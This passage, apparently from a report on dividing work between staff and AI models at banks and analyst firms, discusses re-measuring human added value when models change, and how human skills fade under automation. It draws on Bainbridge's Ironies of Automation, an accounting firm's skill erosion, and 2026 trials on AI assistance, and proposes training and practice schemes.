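A bank shouldn't invent wrong outputs to test its reviewers. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on the people who supervise automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the rate of computer failures would make operators distrust the system. A bank can avoid this by using the model's real mistakes and telling reviewers that some cases in the queue are tests.

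### When the results expire

A measurement of added value applies only to the model, people and mix of cases that were measured. If a new version of the model can read invoices, reviewers may lose most of their advantage on alerts that include documents. An analyst's record from years of steady interest rates may be a poor guide to her forecasts after rates jump. When criminals adopt a new method, the model may start to miss the most in alerts that were once safe to leave to it.

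These changes can come faster than a firm can collect evidence. If the research team's model changed every three to six months, the pace that Nikhil Rathi of the FCA described, its analysts would make only 25 to 50 forecasts alongside each version. The best division of work can also change a lot. In the fact-checking experiment, the predicted share of statements worth referring to people was more than two-thirds lower with a newer model. Older statistical models may stay in use for years, so a firm shouldn't discard a good record just because language models are changing quickly.

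First views are especially useful when a model changes, because people formed them without seeing the model's output. A firm can run the new version on old cases and compare its answers with the first views it already has. It should leave out cases the developers used in training and, for a language model, cases whose outcomes were public before its knowledge cutoff. The comparison gives an early estimate of where people still have an advantage, but it can't show how they will react to the new outputs, so the firm still needs a trial on current cases.

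In its guidance, the Federal Reserve says banks should monitor whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. A firm could remeasure its people's added value after similar changes.

| Trigger | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| A new model version, prompt, threshold or data source | Run the model on old cases, then withhold its output on a random share of new ones |
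| New products, customers or market conditions | Error rates of people and model on the affected cases |
| A new criminal method, or a missed crime reported by the police | A sample of closed alerts with similar features |
| An unexplained jump or fall in the override rate | A second review of recent agreements and overrides |
| High staff turnover, or less time for each case | Accuracy with and without the output |
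| A year without any of these | A smaller round of all the tests |

### How skill fades

Added value can also fall because people get worse at the work, which Bainbridge argued is a likely result of automation. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop practical knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. An experienced operator who spends years watching a machine may therefore be inexperienced by the time she has to take over. That will probably happen when something has gone wrong and she needs more skill than usual.

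*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how staff lost skill at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm bought software that calculated how much its clients' buildings, vehicles and other assets had lost in value, and prepared the tax reports. The software worked so well that the accountants stopped checking its results, although they were legally responsible for them. Explanations of the calculations were available in the software, but the accountants rarely looked at them.

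The firm had appointed one person to keep up with the rules and train the others, but it only encouraged them to attend external training and never tested their skills. In 2015 managers decided to replace several systems with a single one that lacked functions the old ones had. The person with the expertise left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatched figures. The accountants had not allocated certain depreciation differences, because the old software had always done it and some of them didn't know it was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier. It then made training mandatory and had staff write their own manuals, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

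This is a single case based on 25 interviews, and nobody measured the accountants' skills before or after. It is still useful evidence, because neither the staff nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was in use. The tax reports were correct, so a record of final decisions would not have revealed the loss either, and only a test without the software could have done so.

The firm also had years of faster and more accurate work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some skills become obsolete and that keeping them all would waste time. Losing a skill becomes a problem when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand.

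Recent experiments show short-term effects on much simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the second trial, some participants attempted 11 fraction problems with help from GPT-5, which had been given the answers, while others worked without it. Everyone then attempted three more problems alone. Those who had used the AI got 71% right, compared with 77% for the others.

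An earlier trial found a larger gap, 57% against 74%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weaker participants could pass that test with the AI's help. The second trial tested participants before anyone had access to the AI, so its smaller gap is more reliable.

In that trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The two groups had similar scores at the start, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may have other causes.

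The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for participants to forget how fractions work. The gap more likely reflects missed practice and reduced effort, and it is weak evidence about accountants with 15 years' experience. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that people who put more effort into solving problems themselves improved more. How often they asked the AI for help was unrelated to their improvement after the researchers accounted for initial ability and independent effort.

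### Junior staff and the cost of practice

Junior staff may never acquire the skills that senior staff risk losing. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have the same skills. At the accounting firm, two accountants who joined around the time the software arrived never learned the difficult cases as deeply as a longer-serving colleague had.

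A referral arrangement could make this worse. Trainee reviewers used to learn from hundreds of routine alerts before they handled difficult ones. If the model settles the routine alerts, trainees see only the difficult ones and have little sense of what ordinary customers do.

Firms may not notice a gap in skills until their experienced people retire. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use show much more about how people use existing skills than about whether they are forming new ones. It doesn't claim that AI is already damaging learning on a large scale. At a bank, the number of alerts a trainee completes with a model each day isn't evidence that she could decide one without it.

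Trainees seldom get feedback on live alerts, so they could start with old cases whose outcomes the bank knows. A trainee would record her decision and reasons, learn the outcome, and only then see the model's recommendation. If she gets stuck, the system could suggest a document to check instead of giving the answer. The bank could require her to reach a set standard on unfamiliar cases before she reviews live alerts with the model's help.

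Experienced staff need regular practice too. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

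Equity analysts can stay in practice without making the published forecasts less accurate. The five analysts in the earlier example save 200 hours a quarter by letting the model forecast earnings for 50 large companies. If each analyst still forecasts one of those companies by hand, that takes 20 hours in total, a tenth of the time saved. The firm can still publish the model's figures and compare the analysts' forecasts with reported earnings.

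For alert reviewers, the cases with withheld outputs can serve as both practice and a test of whether skill is declining. A bank would need about 290 cases with known answers in each period to detect a fall in unaided accuracy from 80% to 70%. Split among ten reviewers, that is 29 cases each, or about 48 hours of combined work per period at ten minutes a case.

Not every skill is worth the time it takes to maintain. The analysts' own forecasts for large companies may never again improve on the model's, but practice helps them explain the model's figures and take over if it fails. If the firm had a reliable backup model and analysts who could explain both models' figures, it might do better to spend those 20 hours a quarter visiting suppliers of the smaller companies.
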